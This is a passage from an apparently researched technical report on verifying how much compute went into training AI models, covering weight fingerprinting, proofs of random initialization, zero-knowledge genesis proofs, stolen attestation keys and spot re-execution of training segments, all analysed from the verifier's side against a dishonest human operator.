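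Heavy editing weakens the signal. In Thakur and Khoury's small GPT-2 models, quantized copies scored 0.999 and copies with 70% of their weights removed scored at least 0.855, while unrelated models scored at most 0.004. CodeLlama-7B, which is Llama 2 with a lot of further training, scored only 0.336, though no unrelated public model scored above 0.0004. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two of the better methods in its pruning test, REEF and CREF, varied considerably from one pruned model to another.

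Edits that change a model's shape are harder to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool finds no match for SOLAR-10.7B because it can't compare a 48-layer model with a 32-layer one. Zhu and colleagues' test can compare individual layers, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B became the layers of Llama 3.2-3B. They also replaced the MLP layers of a Llama 2 descendant one at a time, training each replacement from scratch, and the test still found the relationship.

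Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can often recover the recipe for a merged model. It estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for Monarch-7B, whose developer had published them as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool would help an operator that had lost its notes, but it needs a list of possible parents. When they left another model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

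An operator that knows the method can also attack it. Thakur and Khoury altered networks to lower their scores. Lowering a score to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. An operator hiding 9×10^25 FLOP might gladly accept a 1.5% loss. These networks were tiny, so the loss for a frontier model could be quite different.

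None of these methods can detect distillation. This would matter more under a stricter treaty than it does under the European Commission's guidelines, which let a provider leave out the older model's compute.

A match also gives only a minimum for the earlier compute. Llemma, another descendant of Llama 2, had 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and Zhu and colleagues' tests still linked the two. If an operator did that much extra training in secret and then claimed to have only slightly edited a downloaded copy of Llama 2, the match would seem to support the claim. The comparison is more useful for finding a parent that the operator hasn't named. If it finds nothing, the checkpoint remains unlinked and the size-based charge still applies, so hiding the parent helps only an operator who can pass the job off as a fresh start.

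## How can a job prove that it started from random weights?

A chain of training records is only as reliable as the evidence that its first job started from random weights. Suppose an operator has a model that took 9×10^25 FLOP and wants to train it for another 3×10^25. If it declares the next job as a fresh start and calls the trained weights a random initialization, the job's record has no parent and the count goes back to zero. The verifier sees a total of 3×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2×10^26. Shavit describes the same trick for snapshots, where the operator could claim that a snapshot of trained weights shows the random values a job began with.

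### Regenerating the weights from a seed

Shavit's remedy uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short number (the seed) into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. The check has four steps.

1. The operator declares the seed, the shape of each tensor and the rule for scaling the random numbers.
2. The trusted hardware hashes the starting weights before the first training step and puts the root in the record.
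3. The verifier later runs the same public generator with the same seed and rebuilds the starting weights.
4. The verifier hashes the result and compares it with the recorded root.

A machine that generated a billion values per second would need about 17 minutes for a model with a trillion weights, and several machines could share the work. If the operator wants to keep the tensor shapes secret, attested software could do the comparison and report only whether the roots match.

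The check works because a seed is far too small to contain a trained model. A 256-bit seed is 32 bytes long, while a billion weights at two bytes each take 2 gigabytes. For a given architecture and scaling rule, the generator can produce at most 2^256 starting models. By Shavit's count, a single chip's shard has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, even with each weight rounded to one bit. If the generator's outputs behave like random draws, the chance that at least one seed gives a particular trained shard is below 2^256 / 2^1,000,000, or 2^(−999,744).

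The operator can still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best. Choosing one of N seeds gives it at most log2(N) bits of influence over the starting weights. A trillion seeds give it 40 bits, enough to fix the signs of 40 weights. To see how little this helps, suppose the operator wants the start that most resembles its trained model. For a model with n weights, the best cosine similarity it can expect from N seeds is roughly

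√(2 ln N / n)

With a billion weights and a trillion seeds, this is about 0.0002. Trying all 2^256 seeds, which nobody could do, would raise it to only 0.0006. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.003 between two unrelated models.

These figures assume that the operator can't choose the generator. If it could, it might write one that contained the trained weights and ignored the seed. A seed of unlimited length could also hide the trained weights, since a 2-gigabyte seed could be the model itself. The verifier should add up the size of everything the operator can choose and make sure the total is tiny compared with the model.

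### Testing whether the weights look random

*Proof-of-Learning*, a scheme for proving who trained a model, uses a statistical test instead of a seed. When someone claims to have trained a model from scratch, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. The test measures the largest gap between two curves:

D = max |F_observed(x) − F_claimed(x)|

F_observed(x) is the fraction of the layer's weights below x, and F_claimed(x) is the fraction expected under the claimed random distribution. A large gap between the two means the weights probably didn't come from that distribution.

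The test can detect ordinary training after only a few steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, at least one layer failed after an average of seven training steps. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a layer failed after one step. At those points, the networks were only 10.5% and 1.1% accurate, barely better than guessing.

But the test ignores the positions of the values in a layer, so an operator can disguise trained weights as random ones. Suppose four trained weights are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, −1.5) and the operator draws four random numbers, −1.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. It replaces the smallest weight with the smallest random number, the next smallest with the next, and so on, which gives (0.8, −0.3, 0.2, −1.1). These values all come from a random draw, but their cosine similarity with the trained weights is 0.99. Doing this to a whole layer would damage the model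 somewhat, though a little more training would probably repair much of the damage.

Encryption would defeat the test more thoroughly, because well-encrypted data passes any practical test of randomness. An operator could present encrypted weights as its random starting weights and have the training program decrypt them in the first step.

The statistical test can also raise false alarms. *Proof-of-Learning* uses a significance level of 1%. If 100 layers were each tested at that level, an honest random start would fail in at least one of them 63% of the time, so the verifier would need a stricter threshold for each layer. The seed check needs no threshold because it only tests whether the hashes match. A statistical test is still useful when an honest operator has lost its seed, but it gives much weaker evidence.

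### Attested code that creates the weights

A matching seed shows that a set of weights is random, but not that the job trained those weights. An operator could record the hash of random weights and then train different ones.

Attested software can close this gap by creating the weights itself. In its fresh-start mode, the approved program would have no function for loading a checkpoint. It would generate the weights in protected memory, set Adam's two averages to zero, hash everything, and train from that same copy. The lineage record would then have an empty parent field and one extra entry:

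g = (seed, generator version, scaling rules, root of the starting weights)

The verifier should count an empty parent field as zero earlier compute only if g is present. Otherwise, it should treat the starting weights as an unlinked checkpoint.

This needs new software, but the confidential GPUs that PAL\*M uses could run it. The entry also lets the verifier repeat the seed check later, which would reveal a bug that left half the weights uninitialised. But the evidence that training began from those weights still depends on the attestation. An operator that had extracted a signing key could sign a correct seed and root for a job that started from trained weights.

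### The genesis proof

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check the first step without trusting the GPU. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Before training, the operator publishes

h = H(H(specification), root(dataset), root(W_0))

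where H is a hash function, the specification describes one complete training step, and W_0 is the set of starting weights. The "genesis proof" then works as follows:

1. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset. The operator has already published h, so it can't change the data or the weights to suit the choice.
2. The operator runs one full training step from W_0 on the records at those positions.
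3. It produces a proof that the records came from the committed dataset and that the step followed the specification.
4. The new weights, W_1, become the first link in a public hash chain.

Checking every multiplication would take too much computation, so the proof covers a random sample. For each large matrix multiplication, the auditor selects 4,605 entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^(−20).

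The genesis proof shows that the operator ran a training step from W_0, but it doesn't show that W_0 was random. An operator could commit to the weights of a finished model and pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the origin of the starting weights to a later upgrade, which they call V8 and haven't built. So the genesis proof and the seed check complement each other:

| Method | Does it show that the weights are random? | Does it show that training began from them? |
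|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Only that the values look random | No |
| Seed check | Yes | No |
| Attested code | Yes, if the hardware and code are sound | Yes, on the same condition |
| Genesis proof | No | Yes, for the first step |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proof would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A smaller batch could reduce the cost to about $1,000. Either amount would be negligible beside a training budget of $100 million. The full system, which also checks later steps, would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mainly because the GPUs would have to produce bit-for-bit identical results every time.

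They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029 if work had started when the paper appeared. They compare this with six to ten years for custom verification chips (Petrie and Aarne's estimate for building FlexHEG into new chips was shorter, at 3.7 to 7.9 years). The 36-month estimate looks optimistic, since they acknowledge that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (calculating the gradients) in a GPU's native number formats for a complete language model, even one with a million weights. If that proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include several of the largest open models.

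### Getting the same random numbers everywhere

An honest operator could fail the seed check because its software generates random numbers differently from the verifier's. For example, PyTorch generates different numbers on a CPU than on a GPU from the same seed. If each chip generates the numbers for its own shard of the weights, a job on 4,096 chips may also start from different weights than the same job on 8,192.

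The remedy resembles the fixed grid for hashing. The generator should calculate each random number from the seed and the weight's place in the full model:

r = G(seed, tensor name, position)

Any chip can then produce its part of the model without knowing how many other chips there are, and adding a layer doesn't change the weights in the other layers.

This also lets the verifier spot-check the starting weights by requesting random blocks, checking each one against the Merkle root, and regenerating only those blocks. If the operator is honest, the blocks reveal nothing secret because they are just random numbers. The sample has to be large enough to catch small changes, since 0.1% of a trillion-weight model is a billion weights, which is enough for a small model. If 0.1% of the blocks had been changed, sampling 46,052 blocks would reduce the chance of missing all the changed ones to 10^(−20),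 by the same arithmetic that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for matrix entries. At 8,192 bytes per block, the sample is 377 MB of data.

Rounding is a more awkward problem. Developers often draw weights from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and a common way to get one from two evenly spread random numbers u and v is

√(−2 ln u) × cos(2πv)

Two processors may round the logarithm or the cosine differently in the last digit, and one different digit changes the hash. The approved software could use its own fixed routines for these functions, or it could draw the weights evenly from a range such as −1/64 to 1/64, which a computer can do without rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list similar requirements for V8, including exact rules for drawing normal random numbers, converting number formats and ordering the weights.

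### Weights that don't start out random

Some parts of a new model start at fixed values rather than random ones. Biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) usually start at zero, and the scaling factors in normalisation layers usually start at one. Developers also give some layers smaller random weights than others to keep early training stable.

The software can offer a short menu of initialization rules, such as "all zeros", "all ones" and "normal with this spread", and apply the operator's choice to each tensor. These choices add only slightly to the information the operator controls. For a model with 1,000 tensors, choosing a 32-bit scale for each adds 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. The menu must not include "use the values in this file".

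Sometimes a developer wants to load part of a model from a file. For example, a new model that accepts images might combine a randomly initialized language network with a trained image network. Because this job doesn't start entirely from random weights, its record should contain a seed for the random tensors and a parent hash for the loaded ones. The compute used to train the image network should also count toward the total.

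### Who chooses the seed?

Letting the operator choose its own random seed matters little for a compute limit. The operator can search for a seed that happens to train well, but it can't choose one that encodes the results of earlier training.

However, a seed from outside can also limit how far back the job's history goes. The software could make the seed by hashing the job's sequence number together with a value from a public beacon, which publishes random numbers that nobody can predict beforehand and anyone can check afterwards. Nobody could then have started training from that seed before the beacon published its value. An operator could still start several jobs and keep the best one, but each attempt would leave a record. The verifier could also supply the seed directly, but then no job could start while the verifier's server was unavailable.

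### Earlier training can enter after a valid start

Proof of a random start establishes only what the weights were before the first step. The data or code can still bring in results from an earlier training run as soon as training begins. Petrie and colleagues call compute hidden in supposed training data an open problem, though probably a solvable one.

The code is the easier route, as in Baker and colleagues' example of a program that overwrites the model with finished weights hidden in its data. Their rule that weights may change only through gradients is necessary, but not enough by itself. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w × x, and suppose training tries to reduce the error ½(wx − y)². The gradient is (wx − y)x. If w is 0.2 and the dataset contains the record x = 1, y = 0.7, the gradient is −0.5. With a learning rate (step size) of 1, the update is

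0.2 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.7

so one ordinary-looking training step has copied the number 0.7 from the dataset into the model. In a larger linear layer, each record could fill a whole column of weights in the same way.

The approved program therefore also has to restrict the loss function (the measure of error), the learning rate and the form of the data. Language-model training is much harder to attack this way, because its data consists of tokens instead of arbitrary numbers and its learning rates are typically far below 1. Limiting the amount of data wouldn't help much, because a trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, only about 1% of a dataset of 40 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes of text per token.

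The order of the data also matters, since an attack like this may need particular records to appear at particular training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require the operator to commit to the dataset before training and to derive every batch from that dataset and a committed seed. If the seed came from a beacon after the operator had committed to the data, the operator couldn't arrange the records in advance.

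Several methods restrict the program itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest a framework that offers developers only a limited set of functions, so that some forbidden programs are impossible to write. Adapting PyTorch would save work, but they warn that code not designed for security may contain vulnerabilities. They also describe a more flexible method, in which the developer declares each operation and the guarantee processor checks a random part of the results. A complete declaration before the job is easier to analyse, but it can't describe a mixture-of-experts model in the standard way, because the route through the network depends on the data. Declaring operations as they happen avoids this problem but produces an estimated 1 GB of records per second for 100,000 accelerators. The strictest approach, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, rejects any operation that isn't in the specification's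 fixed vocabulary.

All of these methods make research less convenient. A developer that invents a new optimizer would have to wait for somebody to examine it, or accept that the verifier will treat the result as an unlinked checkpoint. The size-based charge might be acceptable for small experiments, but the developer would need advance approval for a large run.

### Should a teacher's compute count?

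Even if a program has no loopholes, a new model can benefit from earlier training by learning from an older model's answers. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights took 9×10^25 FLOP to train. It generates 2 trillion tokens of training text, which takes 4×10^24 FLOP at about two operations per weight per token. A student model then starts from a verified random seed and trains on this text using 3×10^25 FLOP.

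| What counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3×10^25 |
| Also generating the text | 3.4×10^25 |
| Also training the teacher | 1.24×10^26 |

The total would be 3.4×10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's guidelines, which count generating the text but not training the teacher. California's definition doesn't mention distillation, and a student with new weights isn't obviously a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count there.

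The FlexHEG method would instead add the teacher's full 9×10^25 FLOP to the student's total, because Petrie and Aarne's logs include all the work that could have influenced a piece of data. This method is hard to evade inside the cluster, but it is crude. It would add the same amount if the teacher had only corrected the spelling in one of the student's training documents.

Leaving out the teacher's training seems reasonable for a law that adds reporting duties above a threshold. A student usually learns only part of what its teacher can do, and so much public text now comes from AI models that a developer might not know which models its own model learned from. But the omission would be a serious gap in a treaty meant to limit what models can do, because an operator could use a model at the limit to train a better student and repeat the process.

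A lineage record could support either rule by listing teachers separately from parents, with each teacher's hash and the number of tokens it supplied. The verifier could then calculate the total with and without the teachers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan something similar for reinforcement learning, where the new model's specification would refer to the training record of any model that scores its answers. Both approaches work only when the other model runs on monitored hardware, because text that an operator buys from another company or collects from the web arrives without a record. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could check samples of incoming data to confirm that people wrote it, but auditors can't tell from a sample how much compute went into an unknown teacher.

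## How can the records be checked if the hardware may be compromised?

An operator that has stolen a signing key from one of its own machines can forge lineage records. Suppose it starts with a model trained using 9×10^25 FLOP and trains it for another 3×10^25 FLOP on machines with no protection. It then writes a record with an empty parent field, a valid random seed, the hash of the approved code and the hash of the finished model, and signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid and every field has the right form, but no job trained that model from that seed. Because the record lists no parent, the verifier counts 3×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2×10^26. The data centre's compute account also balances, because its chips did perform 3×10^25 FLOP in that period.

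Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, warn that the customers of a training service lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. A verifier can make a stolen key less useful by asking for more signatures. If one coordinator signs for 1,024 hosts and the verifier keeps only that signature, one stolen key is enough to forge the record. If the verifier also collects an attestation from every host and checks it against a list of known devices, the operator may need many keys, although anyone who has a method for extracting one key can repeat it.

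### TEE.fail and later findings

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential VM.) The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had extracted keys from Intel's TDX, which PAL\*M relies on, and from AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. Some were secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. An attacker with such keys can also run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without the protection that confidential mode is meant to guarantee.

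The equipment cost less than $1,000. SecurityWeek notes that the attacker needs physical access to the server, which is hard for a stranger to get but not for an operator that owns the building. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notice describes these protections as designed to hold even when an attacker has full control of a machine's software, but checkpoint linking has to assume an opponent that also controls the hardware.

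According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations, so a verifier would be unwise to count on a fix for chips already in use. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not claim that PAL\*M withstands this kind of attack. They assume that the H100 is trustworthy and exclude physical attacks, including swapped GPUs.

*GPUBreach* (2026) reports that faults in an Nvidia GPU's memory can let an attacker write to memory on both the GPU and the host's CPU, tamper with AI models and steal cryptographic keys. This doesn't establish that the same attack works on a data-centre GPU in confidential mode, but hashing doesn't help if an attacker can change the weights after the software has hashed them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of Nvidia's confidential mode, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to work out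 how the parts fit together before they could analyse them, so a lack of published attacks would be weak evidence that the system is secure.

Even without an attack, the verifier has to take the manufacturer's root of trust as given because, as Asad and Grunseid explain, the signed measurements lead back to it. A domestic regulator may accept this, but a state may not if the manufacturer answers to a rival government.

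### Seals, guards and inspections

Stealing keys this way requires physical access, so one response is to control who can touch the machines. Shavit expected inspectors to find damage from most hardware attacks, especially on chips in tamper-evident packaging. But TEE.fail doesn't appear to require opening the processor, so a seal on the chip alone might stay intact. The seal would have to enclose the whole server, and somebody would have to record each time a technician opened it for repairs. The seal would also have to be in place before the operator was first alone with the machine, because a stolen key stays useful after the attack equipment is removed.

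Random inspection is much less effective at catching key theft than at catching a large training run. A large run leaves traces on many chips, but the operator may need to tamper with only one server to steal a key. If inspectors examine 300 of 1,024 servers, they have a 29% chance of including that one, and they must then detect the tampering.

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assumes that both sides are hostile states and treats seals as one of several layers of defence. He proposes that cameras, sensors or guards continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and that inspectors take random samples of the verification equipment. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that unguarded hardware has not been tampered with, and notes that a state can secretly practise an attack on a copy of the equipment.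 Guards should come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another, because either side might try to recruit them.

Special hardware might reduce the need for guards. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes add-ons for AI chips, with fully open designs, that could resist tampering even by states, but this is a design goal and not a test result. Physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres, as Scher and Thiergart note in discussing how to verify where AI chips are.

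### Repeating a random part of the training

The verifier can also check a record without relying on the machine that signed it, by repeating some of the training elsewhere.

1. During the job, the operator sends the hash of each checkpoint to an outside log. It keeps the checkpoints, the settings and the exact order of the training data.
2. After the job, the verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
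3. The operator brings each segment's starting checkpoint, data and code to a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the logged hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the segment and compares the result with the checkpoint that the operator logged.

The verifier must choose which training segments to check after the operator has committed to the hashes. An operator that knew the choice in advance could train only those segments honestly and invent the rest.

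Shavit would disconnect the trusted cluster from all outside networks, so the verifier would learn whether the check succeeded but couldn't take the weights or data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, together with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. It estimates that this could be possible within a few years of serious effort.

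If a fraction q of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the job, so checking takes less compute relative to the job as jobs grow.

Besides a signature, the operator with the stolen key must now supply a series of checkpoints that leads from the random seed to the finished model, and most of the steps between them must give the same result when repeated. But it could train honestly from the seed for a week, replace the weights with those of its older model, and continue honestly from there. Only the segment containing the swap would be false, yet it would hide 9×10^25 FLOP.

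Take the 87-day job from earlier, with 10,000 chips and 3×10^25 FLOP. If each segment lasts a minute, the job has 125,280 segments. The last column in this table gives the chance of finding a single false one:

| Segments checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | Only one is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.08% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 2.4% |

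Longer segments make the verifier more likely to check the false link. Hour-long segments divide the job into only 2,088 parts, so 300 checks have a 14% chance of including the false link. But those checks would also repeat 14% of the training, or 4.3×10^24 FLOP, while checking 300 one-minute segments would repeat only 7×10^22 FLOP. The chance of detecting a single false link equals the share of the job that the verifier repeats.

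It therefore makes sense to combine random checks with targeted ones. The verifier can always repeat the first segment of each job, where a false claim of a fresh start is most likely to show. It can also run quicker tests on every segment and save repetition for those that look odd.

### From Proof-of-Learning to tests of the training data

The 2021 Proof-of-Learning scheme introduced this kind of spot check for trained models. The verifier repeated a few segments of the training and accepted results that were close enough to the recorded ones. The scheme was meant to settle who owned a model, so it only had to catch cheaters who used less compute than the original training.

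Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, review how other researchers broke a scheme for checking training records. An attacker could choose supposedly random starting weights that were close to the finished model but still passed the statistical test. The attacker could also make up training data, or reorder real data, so that each update moved the weights in the desired direction. Another attack was to falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and rely on the verifier being unable to run enough checks. The crudest forgery is a history that starts at the finished weights and takes no training steps.

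Shavit set a harder standard, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, for the training transcripts that operators would supply to explain the snapshots in his scheme. A protocol is J-efficient if checking a transcript takes at most J time. It is F-hard if producing a substantially different transcript that passes takes at least F time. The verifier wants J to be a small fraction of the original training time and F to be longer than that time, because the operator knows the true history and may be willing to spend twice as much to hide it. Shavit left finding such a protocol to future work. In the meantime, he suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, since the operator has to commit to a transcript before learning how the verifier will examine it.

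A lineage record commits the operator to the whole model, whereas each of Shavit's snapshots covers only one chip's shard. An operator who forges a history therefore has to produce all the weights.

Choi and colleagues developed tests cheap enough to run on every segment, using a habit of neural networks. A model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as

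M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

M is the average loss (prediction error) of a checkpoint W on unseen text minus its loss on one training record, d. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.8, M is 0.2. In tests on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion weights, M was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the data. This was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

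The same effect gives an upper estimate of how much declared data an operator skipped. For each record, the verifier calculates how much M rose during the segment. It then sets a threshold that 10% of unseen records fall below. If only 2% of the declared records fall below that threshold, then at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them could have been skipped.

If an operator swaps the weights during a job, the next checkpoint should show no special memory of the data that the job had supposedly just used. The operator could train the substituted weights on that segment's data for a while, but those weights would still lack the fading memory of earlier segments. Choi and colleagues use this fading to catch checkpoints that an operator has spliced together. They also plot how far the weights move in each segment, and a sudden replacement would probably stand out in that plot.

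Choi and colleagues' tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. For a job of 3×10^25 FLOP, that is 3.9×10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-3's entire training used. The tests also require the operator to derive the starting weights and data order from a seed based on the dataset, which blocks attacks that rely on convenient starting weights or made-up updates. They caught every attack on Proof-of-Learning published at the time, but Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests would catch new ones.

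### Exact hashes or a tolerance?

Two honest runs of the same segment often end with slightly different weights, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

A GPU splits such sums across thousands of parallel calculations. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPU models divide the work differently and have different memory delays, so the order of the additions varies between them. Settings that make one GPU model's results repeatable don't make two different models produce the same results. The small differences grow over many training steps.

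The verifier can therefore either accept results within a tolerance or require identical hashes. A tolerance works with ordinary training, but a forger could pass off false results that fall within it. Requiring identical hashes prevents this, but the operator then has to control the rounding.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical hashes on different GPUs. The operator trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. But if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The operator therefore records which way it rounded, and the verifier's GPU rounds the same way.

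Copying every rounding choice would cause new errors. Suppose the operator gets 2.0001 and records "down", while the verifier gets 1.9999. Both would round to 2, but copying "down" would give the verifier 1. So the operator records only the choices for values near the halfway point between two possible results.

With this method, three different Nvidia GPUs produced exactly the same weights when training and fine-tuning ResNet-50 (an image model with 23 million weights) and GPT-2 (117 million weights). These models are tiny by current standards. The experiments also used 64-bit calculations to get reproducible 32-bit results, and GPUs do 64-bit calculations much more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic common in large training runs.

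Exact matches also make it easy to settle a dispute. If the verifier repeats a whole job and gets a different final hash, the two sides compare their hashes from halfway through to see which half contains the first difference, then do the same within that half, and so on. For 125,280 segments, about 17 comparisons identify the first one that differs, and a judge then has to repeat only that segment. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that Proof-of-Learning would need more than 140 times as much storage to compare the weights at every step, and would still make some errors.

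Cankaya prefers to leave the operator's arithmetic unchanged and reproduce its rounding in software. The operator would record the GPU model, the exact weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size (how many inputs the chips process together). The checking computer could then add the numbers in the same order, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-weight model answering prompts, using an emulator he hasn't optimised for speed. Checking training would also require reproducing the rounding in gradients and optimizer updates.

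### SciCheck

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) chose a tolerance. Their system is for scientists who want to verify one another's models. The trainer first publishes a blueprint with the data, architecture and settings. A verifying scientist trains a separate reference model from the same blueprint to learn what honest training looks like. The submitted run must then pass two checks.

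The first compares statistics from each training step, such as the size of the gradient, with those of the reference run. For the second, the trainer commits to a Merkle root of its checkpoints after each epoch (one pass through the data). The verifier picks ten segments of 50 steps, repeats them, and calculates

error = ‖repeated end − committed end‖ / ‖repeated end − start‖

If a weight starts at 1.000 and ends at 1.100 in the repetition, but the trainer committed 1.098, the error is 0.002/0.100, or 2%. If the trainer did no work and committed the starting value again, the error is 100%. The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own reference run.

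Nguyen and colleagues tested 2,700 runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In the main experiment, the system rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed parts of the gradients or corrupted the training data. It also rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the network. Fabricated runs, in which the trainer skipped part of the work and filled the gap with false records, were harder to catch:

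| Share of the run fabricated | Maximum predicted to pass | Passed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | none |

The prediction comes from (1 − q)^10. Almost all misses happened because none of the ten segments fell in the fabricated part. In one other case, the verifier drew a segment in which the trainer had honestly computed 35 of the 50 steps. The segment passed with a 58% error because the tolerance for that image network was 65%. For that type of network, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. A lineage check that allowed an 84% error would be nearly useless for detecting small changes.

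The statistics didn't help detect fabrication, because the trainer reports them and can copy them from genuine training. The best statistical detector was barely better than chance at telling fabricated runs from genuine ones. The repeated segments are the useful part of the design for a compute limit.

Repeating ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. A verifier could not do that much computation for a frontier model, but it could probably set a tolerance from a few short test runs instead.

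SciCheck's handling of storage could be more valuable. Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint every minute for 87 days would take about 1.75 million terabytes. In SciCheck's design, the trainer commits to each epoch, the verifier then draws the segments it will check, and the trainer deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but it creates a weakness. If the verifier will check ten segments in total and has already drawn all ten, the trainer knows it can safely fake the remainder of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently whether to check each segment, so that the trainer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. They haven't yet built the ledger that would hold the commitments.

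In its reported runs, SciCheck had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching a single tampered segment. It also doesn't require the segments to form one chain, so a trainer could commit honest segments from one run and submit the model from another. A verifier can prevent this by checking that each segment's end hash equals the next one's starting hash, and that the last hash belongs to the submitted model. This requires no retraining, and lineage records already link jobs in the same way.

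### What re-execution adds to attestation

| | Attestation | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Main computing cost | Training 10–13% slower on a host with eight GPUs | 0.24% of the job for 300 one-minute segments, plus storage and any cost of exact arithmetic |
| Coverage | Every step on the attested chips | Only the repeated segments |
| What the verifier must trust | The manufacturer, the approved software and the chips' physical security | The checking cluster |
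| What the operator must bring out | Hashes and signed records | Weights, data and code, inside the checking cluster |
| Effect of a stolen key | False records look genuine | No help in making a false segment match |

Exact arithmetic could add more overhead than the repeated segments, since it accounts for most of the 2% to 10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated for their cryptographic proofs.

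Re-execution can confirm that the declared data and code turn the parent checkpoint into the declared output. The verifier can also count the operations in that code to calculate the job's compute without relying on the operator's meter. But re-execution can't establish when the job ran, whether it ran on declared chips, or whether the operator ran other jobs without declaring them. Attestation provides better evidence of when and where a job ran, provided the keys are safe.

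The hashes remain useful even if a signing key is stolen, because the operator can't change a checkpoint once its hash is in an outside log. A sensible arrangement would be to collect signed records for every job and rerun a small sample of training segments, with extra checks for jobs that bring a model's total close to the limit.

### Checking without chips that both sides trust

Re-execution requires both sides to trust the cluster that does the checking. The operator would worry that chips supplied by the verifier could leak its model weights, and the verifier would doubt results from chips the operator supplied. Cankaya recommends giving up on chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that sabotage during a chip's manufacture can be almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three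 decades on electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

His alternative is to have several computers do the same check. At least three small clusters would sit in a sealed-off part of the operator's data centre: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They would use different hardware, software and suppliers. A check would work like this:

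1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to examine, over an optical link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The operator supplies the matching data to all three clusters.
3. Each cluster checks the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. The system compares the three results and releases an answer only if they agree. Both sides receive the same copy.

Someone trying to cheat would have to corrupt all three clusters in the same way. Any of them can still use an ordinary GPU that its owner doesn't fully trust. A small, simple controller sends the GPU the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so compromised hardware can't just return that result.

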